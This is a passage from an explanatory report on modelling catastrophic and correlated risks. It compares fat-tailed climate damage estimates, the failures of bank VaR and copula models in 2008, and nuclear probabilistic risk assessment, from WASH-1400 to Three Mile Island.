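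Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail does not by itself make expected marginal utility infinite. If the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of its old level shrinks like c^a, expected marginal utility is finite whenever a is greater than η. He estimated a from falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got about 4 for falls of more than 15% but 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Taking 3 as a round figure, he concluded that the theorem would require an η of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

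That threshold looks one too high, because Nordhaus used the exponent for cumulative probability in a formula that takes the exponent for the density. With a = 3, an η of 3 is enough, and Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, considers 3 close to economists' median estimate. The historical record is therefore weaker evidence against the theorem than Nordhaus thought. Both sides also extrapolate from national disasters to a world with almost nothing left.

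The two economists also disagreed about the climate evidence. In 2009, Weitzman used 22 published studies, plus an allowance for greenhouse gases released by warming, to suggest a 5% chance of eventually exceeding 10°C and a 1% chance of exceeding 20°C. Nordhaus objected that Weitzman had averaged the studies' 95th percentiles, when combining partly independent studies should narrow the range. He also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide cannot cause much more than 11°C of warming. Warming itself releases carbon dioxide, so the historical correlation between the two overstates how much the gas warms the planet and can serve as an upper bound. This is a good reason to discard the 20°C scenario, but 11°C might still be enough to ruin the world economy.

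In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), the economist Robert Pindyck accepts that fat tails combined with the standard utility function imply giving up close to 100% of GDP to cut emissions. He thinks this shows that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense. If marginal utility is capped, its expected value is finite however fat the tail is.

Pindyck adds that a thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. For example, if greenhouse gases settled at the equivalent of 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide, Weitzman's thin-tailed distribution would give a 25% chance of at least 6°C of warming, and his fat-tailed one 22%. The thin-tailed distribution has less probability at the far extreme and more among outcomes that are merely very bad. If all the harm came from passing 6°C and further warming added none, the case for cutting emissions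 would be stronger under the thin-tailed distribution.

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls infinity a "side show". His main concern is that the finite number depends heavily on how the analyst removes the infinity.

Weitzman's 2009 paper already contained a way to do so. It put a floor under consumption, based on how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death. Studies of individuals imply that a life is worth roughly 100 times a year's consumption. For civilisation as a whole, Weitzman also tried a multiple of 1,000, since losing it would presumably be worse than losing one person. If there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, then with η at 2, a multiple of 1,000 and no discounting, people would give up 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. With a multiple of 100, the same formula gives 33%.

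Both answers are finite, and no experiment can determine which value is correct. The critics were right to reject the infinite result, but Weitzman's warning doesn't depend on it.

### How two guesses compound

A fat tail in temperature has little effect on the calculation if the damage function is mild. In the version of DICE that Weitzman examined, 10°C of warming reduces output by 19%. If the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries, that loss leaves people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times.

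Weitzman therefore proposed a steeper curve in 2012. The share of output that remains after T degrees of warming is

1 / [1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754].

This is the older DICE formula plus a final term, which is tiny at low temperatures but accounts for most of the loss near 6°C. The curve gives a loss of 2.9% at 3°C, 50% at 6°C and 99% at 12°C. A quadratic with the same loss at 3°C gives only 11.6% at 6°C. At 2°C the two curves differ by about 0.3 percentage points, so experience to date gives little basis for choosing between them.

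Estimating the probability of reaching 6°C also requires extrapolation. Weitzman fitted a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution to the same two judgements about the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide: a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The thin-tailed distribution gives a 1.9% chance of at least 6°C, and the fat-tailed one gives 6.4%. Multiplying each probability by each loss gives the contribution of a 6°C outcome to the expected loss, as a share of output.

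| Damage function | Thin tail (1.9% chance) | Fat tail (6.4% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (11.6% loss) | 0.22% | 0.74% |
| Weitzman's curve (50% loss) | 0.95% | 3.2% |

Changing the damage function multiplies the result by 4.3, changing the tail multiplies it by 3.4, and changing both multiplies it by more than 14. An analyst could reasonably ignore the 6°C scenario under the two milder choices, but under the two harsher ones this unlikely scenario adds more to the expected loss than 3°C of warming would if that warming were certain.

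The table treats all warming above 6°C as if it were 6°C, which hides a much larger difference between the results at higher temperatures. At 12°C, the same multiplication gives 0.8% of output for the harsher pair of choices and about a hundred-millionth of 1% for the milder pair.

Better climate science has widened the relative gap between thin-tailed and fat-tailed estimates of extreme warming. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) says the IPCC's 2021 report gave a 66% probability that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 2.5 to 4°C of warming. The top of the range had been 4.5°C in 2007. If half of the remaining probability lies above 4°C, refitting the two distributions lowers the thin-tailed chance of 6°C to about 0.2% and the fat-tailed chance to 3.7%. These estimates now differ by a factor of nearly 18. The new evidence about the middle of the distribution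 therefore makes the extremes look negligible only if an analyst has already assumed a thin tail.

The 50% loss at 6°C is an assumption. Weitzman picked the losses at 6°C and 12°C by hand, and wrote that "all damage functions are made up". He also stressed that 12°C of warming would probably take millennia, although he calculated the harm as if it would arrive in 150 years.

### Should economists keep the models?

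Pindyck criticised IAMs more harshly in articles published in 2013 and 2017, arguing that they create a false impression of knowledge and precision. Modellers choose the discount rate and the damage function with little theory or data to guide them, and their models reveal almost nothing about catastrophic outcomes, which he considered the most important influence on the right carbon price. He preferred to ask experts directly about the chance of a catastrophe and the emission cuts needed to avoid it. The table above supports his complaint, because a report that gave only one of its four results, to two decimal places, would badly mislead a government.

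Weitzman still wanted economists to use cost-benefit analysis, which he called "valuable, even indispensable" for organising information and keeping score. He also wanted them to publish results for many assumptions about extremes, and to be more modest about all of the results.

The best argument for keeping the models is that they make comparisons consistent. An analyst can hold population, growth and the discount rate fixed, change one policy or one disputed assumption, and see how much the result changes. An expert who names a carbon price without a model also makes assumptions about damage and probability, but nobody else can change one of them and recalculate. If one policy beats another in all four cells of the table, that ranking deserves some trust. Otherwise, the choice between them depends on guesses about the extremes.

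Nordhaus notes that policies can be meaningfully compared even when the total expected loss is infinite. If no policy could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, for example, those impacts should not affect the choice between policies. This reasoning is less useful for climate change, because cutting emissions changes the odds of the worst outcomes. In Weitzman's fat-tailed case, the chance of eventually reaching 12°C of warming is 0.11% if greenhouse gases settle at 400 parts per million and 2.8% if they settle at 800.

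### A fat tail is not a cascade

Cascades can produce a fat tail, but so can uncertainty. In the dismal theorem, the fat tail comes entirely from the analyst's uncertainty about the spread of outcomes, not from one failure causing another. A modeller who gave DICE a fat-tailed distribution of warming might get a much higher carbon price even if the model included no cascades.

Cascades can also occur in a model with no fat tail. Cai describes a family of models that adds tipping points and random shocks to DICE. The modellers bounded the shocks so that expected welfare would stay finite, and allowed the damage from tipping to take only a limited set of values. Both distributions therefore have a maximum, which makes them thin-tailed by definition. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek used this framework for their 2016 study, where five interacting tipping points produced the roughly eightfold rise in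 the social cost of carbon.

Part of that increase comes from counting five tipping events, but the links between them also matter. Nordhaus found in 2019 that the loss of the Greenland ice sheet adds little to the total cost of climate change. Cai notes that the 2016 results are consistent with that finding if the tipping events do not interact.

The links between tipping points also change what a government should do after a disaster. In the versions with a single tipping point, the social cost of carbon is high beforehand, because each tonne makes the event more likely, and drops once the event happens, because there is nothing left to prevent. When tipping points are linked, crossing one can instead make the social cost of carbon jump, because the others have become more likely. Two models could therefore assign the same probability to every level of total loss and still imply opposite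 changes in the social cost of carbon after the Greenland ice sheet passes its threshold.

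## Why did bank risk models fail to foresee the 2008 crisis?

Bank risk models gave little warning of the losses of 2007 and 2008, even though risk managers had a much better chance of finding their mistakes than climate economists do. Risk managers could compare forecasts with results every trading day, while climate economists may wait decades to learn whether their damage estimates were right. Risk managers also had long price records and regulators who checked their work.

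### How a bank computes Value at Risk

Before the crisis, banks mainly measured their trading risk with Value at Risk (VaR). If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is €2 million, it expects to lose more than €2 million on 1% of days, which is two or three trading days a year.

One way to compute VaR is to take the bank's current holdings, work out what they would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days, and read off the fifth-worst result. A quicker way is to estimate the standard deviation of returns from recent prices and assume they follow a bell curve. *To VaR, or Not to VaR, That is the Question* (2021) quotes the rule from the 1996 manual for RiskMetrics, a system from the bank J.P. Morgan: outcomes fall 1.65 or more standard deviations below the mean only 5% of the time. They fall 2.33 or more below it only 1% of the time. A €100 million portfolio with a daily standard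 deviation of 1% has a VaR of €1.65 million at the 95% level and €2.33 million at the 99% level.

Turbulent days tend to come in clusters, so risk managers often give recent days more weight. The RiskMetrics formula for daily data is

Tomorrow's variance = 0.94 × today's variance + 0.06 × (today's return)².

If the standard deviation has been 1% and the portfolio falls by 5% in a day, the estimate for the next day rises to 1.56%. VaR therefore rises by more than half, but only after the loss. Sixty trading days later, the weight on the day of the loss has shrunk to 2.4% of its initial value.

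VaR also doesn't measure the size of losses beyond the threshold. A trader who sells insurance against a market crash might collect a small premium on most days and lose €100 million on one day in 1,000. The 99% VaR of this trade would be zero whether the loss were €100 million or €10 billion, because the loss comes on fewer than 1% of days.

Even Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics who has criticised VaR models for more than two decades, accepts that they help a bank manage small, frequent losses. In *Blame the models* (Danielsson, 2008), he objects that people also relied on them for events that threaten the whole financial system. He found that the most common models gave very inconsistent forecasts even for VaR, which is perhaps the easiest quantity to forecast.

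### The "25-standard deviation" days of August 2007

In August 2007, the investment bank Goldman Sachs announced that its Global Equity Opportunities fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, its chief financial officer, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

Newspapers reported that such a move should happen once in 100,000 years. Dowd and colleagues calculated that, if daily losses follow a bell curve, the expected wait is about 10^135 years. The chance on any given day is similar to that of winning the British national lottery 21 or 22 times in a row. They concluded that Goldman and the other banks that gave similar accounts were either incredibly unlucky or incompetent.

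A defender could reply that real losses have fat tails. Under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a plausible choice for daily returns, a 25-standard-deviation loss comes about once in 300 years. Dowd and colleagues dismiss this reply in a footnote, arguing that even multiplying the normal distribution's probability by 10^100 would make no practical difference, but a fat tail can raise it by a much larger factor.

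Viniar's "several days in a row" is harder to explain. If each day's return were independent of the last, even this fat-tailed curve would produce two such losses in a row only once in about 22 million years. A better curve for single days would therefore not have fixed the model. Something lasting had changed in the market and caused large losses on several consecutive days.

The remark is also strong evidence against the bell curve. Taleb makes this argument in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* about Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. He recalls hearing two of its partners excuse the loss as a "10 sigma" (10 standard deviation) event. A loss that large has a probability of about 8 in 10^24 under a bell curve, but about 2 in 10,000 under the fat-tailed Student-t curve above. Someone who had given the Student-t curve only a one-in-a-million chance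 of being right should have favoured it by odds of about 28 trillion to one after seeing the loss.

### Turning risky mortgages into safe bonds

Mortgage losses started the crisis, and here the central problem was how to estimate the chance of many borrowers defaulting together.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains pooling and tranching with two bonds that each pay $1 and have a 10% chance of defaulting. A bank pools the bonds and sells two securities, called tranches, backed by the pool. The junior tranche takes the first $1 of losses, so the senior tranche loses money only if both bonds default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is 1%, and the bank has made a fairly safe security out of risky ones. If the bonds always default together, the chance is 10%, and the senior tranche is no safer than either bond.

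The same thing happens on a larger scale with mortgages. Suppose a pool of 100 loans has an average default rate of 5%, and a tranche loses money only if more than 20 of them default. If the loans default independently, the chance of a loss is about 2 in 100 million.

Suppose instead that one year in 20 is a housing slump in which 30% of loans default, and that in other years the rate is 3.7%. The average is still 5%. But in a slump, the pool will almost certainly have more than 20 defaults, so the tranche has about a 5% chance of losing money. That is over two million times the first answer, yet a record of ordinary years would hardly distinguish the two cases.

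Rating agencies knew that defaults were correlated, and the software of all three large agencies used versions of a method called the Gaussian copula. In its simplest form, the analyst gives each loan i a hidden score

X_i = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z_i,

where M represents the state of the economy and is the same for every loan, Z_i represents the borrower's own luck, and both follow a standard bell curve. A loan defaults if its score falls into the lowest 5%. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between any two scores. Because M affects every loan, a very low M produces many defaults at once.

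We can compare this method with the slump example by setting ρ to about 0.23, which gives any two loans the same chance of defaulting together in both.

| Assumption about 100 loans | More than 20 default | More than 30 default |
|---|---|---|
| Independent defaults | 2 in 100 million | 1 in 10^16 |
| Gaussian copula, ρ = 0.23 | About 3% | About 0.8% |
| One slump year in 20 | About 5% | About 2.3% |

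The copula's answer is too low here, but it is far closer than assuming independence would be. An analyst who knew the right correlation would not have called this tranche safe.

The Gaussian copula's characteristic weakness is that it has no tail dependence, the tendency of several quantities to be extreme at the same time. Take two loans whose scores have a correlation of 0.5. If one score is in its worst 5%, the other has a 24% chance of being in its worst 5% too. The chance is 13% for the worst 1%, and 2.3% for the worst 1 in 10,000. For any correlation below 1, this chance falls toward zero as the threshold gets more extreme, so the loans behave almost as if they were independent. A copula built from a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom keeps the chance at about 25% for these two loans, however extreme the threshold.

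The flaw therefore matters most for pools of assets that rarely default. Before the crisis, banks built many such pools out of tranches that already had good ratings.

### How small errors destroyed AAA ratings

Coval and colleagues simulated this repackaging, starting with 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting over five years, investors recovered half the value of a defaulted bond, and the default correlation within each pool was 0.2. In each pool, a middle tranche absorbed losses between 6% and 12% and earned the lowest investment-grade rating. A senior tranche absorbed all losses above 12% and earned AAA, the highest rating.

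They then put the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided it in the same way. The new middle tranche also earned a AAA rating. That rating depended on treating defaults in different pools as independent, which is a poor assumption for mortgages because a nationwide fall in house prices affects every pool.

They then raised the default probability of the bonds from 5% to 7.5%, and the repackaged middle tranche fell from AAA to the BBB range. At 10%, that tranche lost half its expected payoff, while the original senior tranches lost only about 0.01%.

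Much of the real market resembled the fragile second layer. Coval and colleagues report that the share of such deals backed by other structured securities grew from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006. Many of the underlying loans were subprime mortgages, made to borrowers with weak credit. The loans in a pool often came from the same region and year, so they were likely to default together. Lending on this scale was also new, so analysts had little history for estimating the default rate or the correlation.

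By mid-2007, 37,000 structured securities in the United States had the top rating, AAA. Roughly 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. In 2007, Moody's downgraded 14% of the AAA tranches it had rated in deals backed by mortgages and similar loans. Of 30 AAA tranches that the investment bank Merrill Lynch sold in such deals that year, 27 were later downgraded to junk. An index of BBB mortgage securities fell from above 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

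### When everyone sells at once

The copula treats the housing market as something that happens to lenders, like the weather. But in a crisis, lenders' reactions also move prices. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) use that term for risk that the financial system itself generates and amplifies. It appears when people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings.

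Their main illustration is the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames that opened in London in June 2000 and began to sway violently within moments. People walking at random push a bridge sideways in different directions, so the pushes mostly cancel. But when the bridge moved a little, everyone on it adjusted their balance at the same moment, which pushed it further and made them adjust again. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, and adding ten more made it increase sharply. An engineer who treated each step as independent would have put the probability of a thousand people falling into step close to zero, but on a crowded, breezy day it was close to one.

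VaR limits can synchronise banks in the same way. Suppose a bank has €50 million of capital and its VaR limit allows it to hold assets worth 20 times that, or €1 billion, which it does. If prices fall by 1%, it loses €10 million and has €40 million of capital left. It can now hold only €800 million of assets, so it must sell €190 million, or 19% of its portfolio.

One bank could do this without much effect on the market. But if many banks hold similar assets and use similar models, they all sell together. If their sales push prices down by another 1%, our bank's capital falls to €32 million and it must sell another €152 million. Estimated volatility also rises, which raises VaR and tightens the limit further.

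Danielsson and Shin find this pattern in the stock market crash of October 1987. Some investors followed a strategy called portfolio insurance, which required them to sell shares as prices fell, and they planned as if there would always be buyers. Formal programmes covered about $100 billion, or roughly 3% of the market. Prices dropped by around 10% between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October, and the investors' models called for sales of about $12 billion. The investors had sold only $4 billion by the time the market opened on Monday 19 October, the day of the crash.

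LTCM collapsed in a similar way. Traders at other funds and at large investment banks copied its profitable trades, and calm markets encouraged them to borrow more. When some of them began to unwind these trades in the summer of 1998, their losses forced the others to sell too.

### Why calm data cannot reveal the danger

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, built a mathematical model of this feedback. Its banks don't mind risk at all, but a rule keeps their VaR no higher than their capital. Other investors buy more when prices fall. The volatility of prices comes out as

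Volatility = s × w × e^(−w) × Ei(w).

Here s is the volatility that outside news alone would cause, w is the size of the other investors relative to the banks' capital, and Ei is a standard function called the exponential integral.

In their illustration, s is 40% a year. When the banks have plenty of capital and w is 0.5, they absorb most shocks and volatility is only about 5.5%. If the banks then lose five sixths of their capital, w rises to 3 and volatility to about 59%, even though nothing about the outside news has changed.

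An analyst with a long record from the calm period would estimate volatility at 5.5%, and more data of the same kind would make the analyst more confident in that estimate. The record contains no day on which the limits forced every bank to sell, so the analyst cannot learn from it what happens on such a day. In the model, prices of unrelated assets also start to move together when capital is low, because the same banks are selling all of them. This makes diversification less useful when a bank needs it.

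Danielsson and colleagues think that treating market risk as external may be harmless on 99.9% of trading days but not on the other 0.1%. They count fewer than a dozen episodes of extreme international turmoil in about fifty years, each with different causes, which leaves very little data for estimating how the next one will unfold.

They also expect the ordinary models to overestimate risk during a crisis, when the recent data are full of forced sales. The low estimates in good times encourage banks to borrow too much, and the high estimates in bad times make them sell too much. *Model risk of risk models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2017) adds that different models give similar readings in calm periods and disagree much more in distress. Their agreement in calm periods is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

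### Connections that absorb small shocks and spread large ones

Banks also lend to each other, so one bank's failure can directly cause another's. *Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010) calls the resulting system "robust-yet-fragile" because contagion may be unlikely but can be extremely widespread when it happens.

In the March 2008 version of the paper, Gai and Kapadia simulated 1,000 banks. Each had capital worth 4% of its assets and had lent 20% of its assets to other banks, split evenly among its borrowers. A bank with four borrowers has lent 5% of its assets to each, so a single default wipes out its capital. A bank with eight has lent 2.5% to each, so it survives one default but not two.

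They then made one random bank fail, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each average number of connections. Contagion, which they defined as the failure of more than 5% of banks, was most likely when banks had three or four borrowers on average, when it happened in about 80% of trials. With more than eight, it happened in at most 5 of the 1,000 trials, but each time all 1,000 banks failed. An observer who watched a few hundred initial failures in such a system might see no contagion and conclude that the system was safe.

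Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved a related result for networks in which every bank lends and borrows the same total amount, and that amount is large enough for losses to spread. The network in which every bank lends equally to every other is the safest if the shock is smaller than all the banks' combined spare funds, but one of the least stable if the shock is larger.

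Suppose ten banks can each absorb a loss of €1 million, and one of them loses €8 million. It absorbs €1 million and passes the remaining €7 million on to the banks it is connected to. If all ten banks are connected, the other nine each lose about €0.8 million and survive. If the banks form two separate groups of five, the other four in its group each lose €1.75 million and fail.

With a loss of €12 million, the divided system now does better. In the connected system, the other nine banks have to absorb €11 million, which is more than they have, so all ten fail. In the divided system, five banks fail and the other five are unharmed. The excess loss falls on depositors and other outside creditors of the failed group. As with the overloaded power lines, connections that protect the system from a small shock can make the whole system fail after a large one.

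The practical importance of such chains of default is less clear. Gai and Kapadia cite simulations using data on actual lending between banks, which found relatively little scope for contagion from a single failure in the United States and Britain, and somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands. Their own model assumes that banks are connected at random and that lenders recover nothing from a failed bank. Allowing some recovery makes contagion less likely without changing the general pattern. Contagion is more likely when a recession has already reduced every bank's capital, or when forced sales lower the value of the surviving banks' assets. Tests that start with one failure among healthy banks leave out both conditions.

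### Was the mathematics to blame?

Defenders of the models can point to much evidence that people misused them. Coval and colleagues recount a March 2007 call between the rating agency Fitch and the investment firm First Pacific Advisors. Fitch's staff said their model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few percent a year, as they had for 50 years. They said the model would "break down completely" if prices fell by 1% to 2% a year for a long time, and that the damage might reach tranches rated AA or AAA.

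No copula could have produced accurate ratings from that input. Moody's also admitted that a software error had given AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities.

Incentives made matters worse. The banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings. In 2005, a committee of central bankers judged this conflict of interest no more severe for structured products than for ordinary bonds. A year later, an analytical manager at one rating agency wrote that he hoped everyone would be "wealthy and retired" before the "house of cards" fell. International rules also let banks hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones, which encouraged them to buy anything rated AAA.

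Coval and colleagues think better statistics could have fixed part of the problem. An analyst who is unsure of the default rate and the correlation can average over their plausible values, much as Weitzman did with the spread of climate outcomes. Far fewer securities would then have earned an AAA rating, which suggests why the agencies had little reason to do this. The result also supports the defence, since analysts using the same copula would have had a useful warning if they had accounted for uncertainty about its inputs.

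The defence is convincing for many of the mortgage ratings, but less so for VaR and forced sales. A bank could have used VaR exactly as intended, with accurate prices and honest staff, and still have had no estimate of what would happen when its competitors hit their limits on the same day. Fitch's assumption was partly a bad input and partly a bad structure. Anyone could have changed the growth rate, but building a model that works only while house prices rise is a clear case of assumed resilience.

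### From VaR to expected shortfall

After the crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, first told banks to add a second VaR calculated from a period of market stress. Its Basel III rules of 2010 raised capital requirements and limited total borrowing regardless of what a bank's risk model estimates. They also created a capital buffer that supervisors can increase in booms and release in downturns. Supervisors came to rely more on stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a specified disaster.

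In standards published in 2016 and revised in 2019, the committee replaced VaR with expected shortfall as the main measure of trading risk in banks' own models. Expected shortfall at the 97.5% level is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. If losses follow a bell curve, it is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 99% VaR of 2.33, so the change would make little difference to a bank with thin-tailed risks.

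A trader who sells crash insurance would notice the difference between value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall. At the 97.5% level, a loss of €100 million on one day in 1,000 has a VaR of zero but an expected shortfall of €4 million. If the loss were €10 billion, VaR would still be zero, but the expected shortfall would be €400 million.

Expected shortfall also removes a way to hide risk. Suppose two traders each have an independent 0.7% chance of losing €100 million in a day. Each has a 99% VaR of zero, but together they have a 1.4% chance of at least one loss, so their combined VaR is €100 million. A bank that added up VaR trader by trader would report no risk. If it added up their expected shortfalls instead, the sum would never be less than the expected shortfall of the combined portfolio.

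But the bank still has to estimate the losses beyond the threshold. If it relies on 250 days of data, there is a 78% chance that the one-in-1,000-day crash isn't in them, in which case the estimated expected shortfall of the insurance trade would also be zero. The Basel rules reduce this problem by making banks calibrate the measure to a past period of stress, which helps if the next crisis resembles an earlier one.

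In *The One-in-a-Thousand-Day Problem*, Danielsson (2024) argues that the worst damage comes when banks suddenly stop pursuing profit and start trying to survive. A bank that bought cheap assets last month may now refuse to buy at any price. Statistics from normal times describe the earlier behaviour, so even with plenty of such data, we cannot estimate how likely a crisis is or predict what banks will do in one. He also thinks regulators cannot forbid the change, because it comes from a natural desire for self-preservation.

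This argues strongly against using any such number to forecast a crisis, but less strongly against making banks hold more capital. In Danielsson and colleagues' model, well-capitalised banks calm the market, and the researchers support capital rules that tighten in booms and loosen in downturns. But banks must be able to use this buffer. The researchers repeat the economist Charles Goodhart's story about a traveller who arrives at a station late at night and finds a single taxi. The driver refuses to take him because local regulations require one taxi to be at the stand at all times.

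They also doubt that better capital rules alone would stop forced selling. Banks still set traders' limits with formulas like VaR, lenders still demand more collateral when prices fall, and clearing houses, which guarantee trades between banks, still collect payments every day. Each of these practices protects the institution that uses it but can force others to sell into a falling market.

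## How do engineers model failures that share a cause or spread?

Researchers who build quantitative AI risk models mostly use nuclear engineering as their template, not climate economics or banking. Touzet and colleagues adapt reactor engineers' diagrams to AI, although they also look to aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. Reactor engineers have long had to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened. They use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates the probability of an accident from the rates of smaller failures that happen often enough to count, such as a stuck valve or a generator that won't start.

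### Event trees and fault trees

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first full-scale PRA, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known by its report number, WASH-1400. The study combines two kinds of diagram: event trees, which trace the possible consequences of a mishap, and fault trees, which work back from a failed system to its possible causes.

WASH-1400 illustrates the event tree with a large break in a pipe that carries cooling water. The outcome depends on whether the plant has electric power, whether the emergency cooling works, whether sprays and filters remove radioactivity from the air, and whether the containment building holds. Each of these four either works or fails, which gives 16 paths. But none of the other systems can work without power, so the analyst can cross out about half of the paths. The probability of a remaining path is the frequency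 of the pipe break multiplied by the probability of each failure along the path, given the earlier failures.

A fault tree supplies those failure probabilities. The safety systems need alternating current to run the pumps and direct current to run the controls that switch the alternating current on. Power fails if either is lost, so the analyst joins the two failures with an "OR" gate and adds their probabilities. If each fails one time in 1,000, power fails about one time in 500.

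The alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail. This is an "AND" gate, so the analyst multiplies the two probabilities. If the grid fails one time in 50 and the diesels one time in 20, both fail one time in 1,000. The analyst continues down the tree until every branch ends in a part with a failure record.

Suppose the pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation. The trees then imply that a break followed by a loss of power happens once in five million years, which is too rare to check by observation. This estimate depends on the multiplication at the AND gate, which is correct only if the diesels have a one-in-20 chance of failing when the grid has already failed. If a flood could disable both, the true frequency would be much higher.

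### What WASH-1400 found

Earlier attempts to estimate reactor risk had failed to account properly for common causes. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that in the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, hired a contractor to estimate the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. The estimates ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10^16 a year. At the lowest estimate, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before its first such accident. Officials recognised that the contractor had no good way to estimate common causes, and they never published the report that the numbers were meant to support.

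Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team of about 60 people who produced WASH-1400. The team looked for hardware shared by several systems and for cases where one worker might make the same mistake on several machines. They still called common causes the most uncertain area of the study.

Their main estimate was that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Most melts would kill nobody outside the plant. For 100 reactors, the executive summary estimated that accidents killing at least 1,000 people would happen once in a million years, about as often as meteorites would kill that many.

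The team left out sabotage because they found no convincing way to estimate its probability. This is understandable, but it means the total was calculated as if the probability of sabotage were zero. A leak term, which represents causes the model doesn't list, would at least have shown readers that something was missing.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed how easily one event can defeat many safeguards. According to Bartel, it burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. Operators could no longer monitor the plant normally and had to make emergency repairs to shut it down safely. The WASH-1400 team added an estimate for such fires in an appendix.

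### The NRC's partial retreat

A review chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reported on the study in September 1978. Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, told Congress in a policy statement that the reviewers could not determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. They believed the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, partly because there was little data and partly because nobody could properly quantify failures that share a cause. They also thought the executive summary gave readers too favourable an impression of reactor risks.

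The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. But its staff could still use PRA to compare designs and rank accident sequences by importance. Lewis said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his group had recommended much wider use of the method to find weaknesses.

This was a sensible compromise, because many errors cancel when an analyst compares two similar designs. If every valve fails twice as often as the analyst thinks, the analyst will usually still identify the safer design. Errors about common causes cancel less reliably, as an example below shows.

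### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators believed the valve had closed, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

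Emergency pumps came on automatically, but the operators thought the system was overfilling and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Part of the core melted. The commission concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had left the pumps alone.

WASH-1400 had warned about this kind of accident. It found that small leaks were much more likely than the huge pipe breaks the NRC concentrated on, and could have the same consequences. It also predicted that the containment building would limit the release from most meltdowns, which is what happened. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes the study as prophetic.

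WASH-1400 had no sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps they needed. The automatic pumps and the trained operators were supposed to be two safeguards, but in practice the operators disabled the pumps. The team had studied a different make of reactor, which partly excuses the omission, although a misleading light could fool operators at any plant.

The commission also wrote that, by WASH-1400's figures, an accident like this should have been expected within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had run. This can't be true of the meltdown, because at one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt within 400 reactor-years is only 2%. The statement makes more sense for the leak, which WASH-1400 predicted plants would survive in nearly every case. The accident shows where the study relied on the assumption that plants would be resilient, though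 one accident can't prove the prediction wrong.

### How much does a shared cause matter?

Redundant parts are useful only if their failures are as independent as possible, as Paté-Cornell emphasises. The simplest way to allow for partial dependence is the beta-factor method, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s. The analyst divides each part's failures into those that affect it alone and those that take out its twins as well. The shared portion is called β (beta). If Q is the probability that one part fails, then for two parts

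P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]².

The earlier example of two power lines, each down 1% of the time, had a β of 50%. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and β is 10%, the shared cause alone disables both 0.1% of the time. Each also fails independently 0.9% of the time, so both fail by coincidence another 0.0081% of the time. The total is 0.1081%, or about one time in 925.

| Shared portion of failures (β) | Two safeguards all fail | Three safeguards all fail |
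|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a third safeguard cuts the risk by a factor of 100 if failures are independent, but by only about 7% if β, the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a shared cause, is 10%.

Ignoring β can also make an analyst choose the worse design. An analyst who assumes that generators fail independently will prefer three in one basement to two in separate buildings. But if β is 10% in the basement and 1% for the separate buildings, the two generators are about five times safer.

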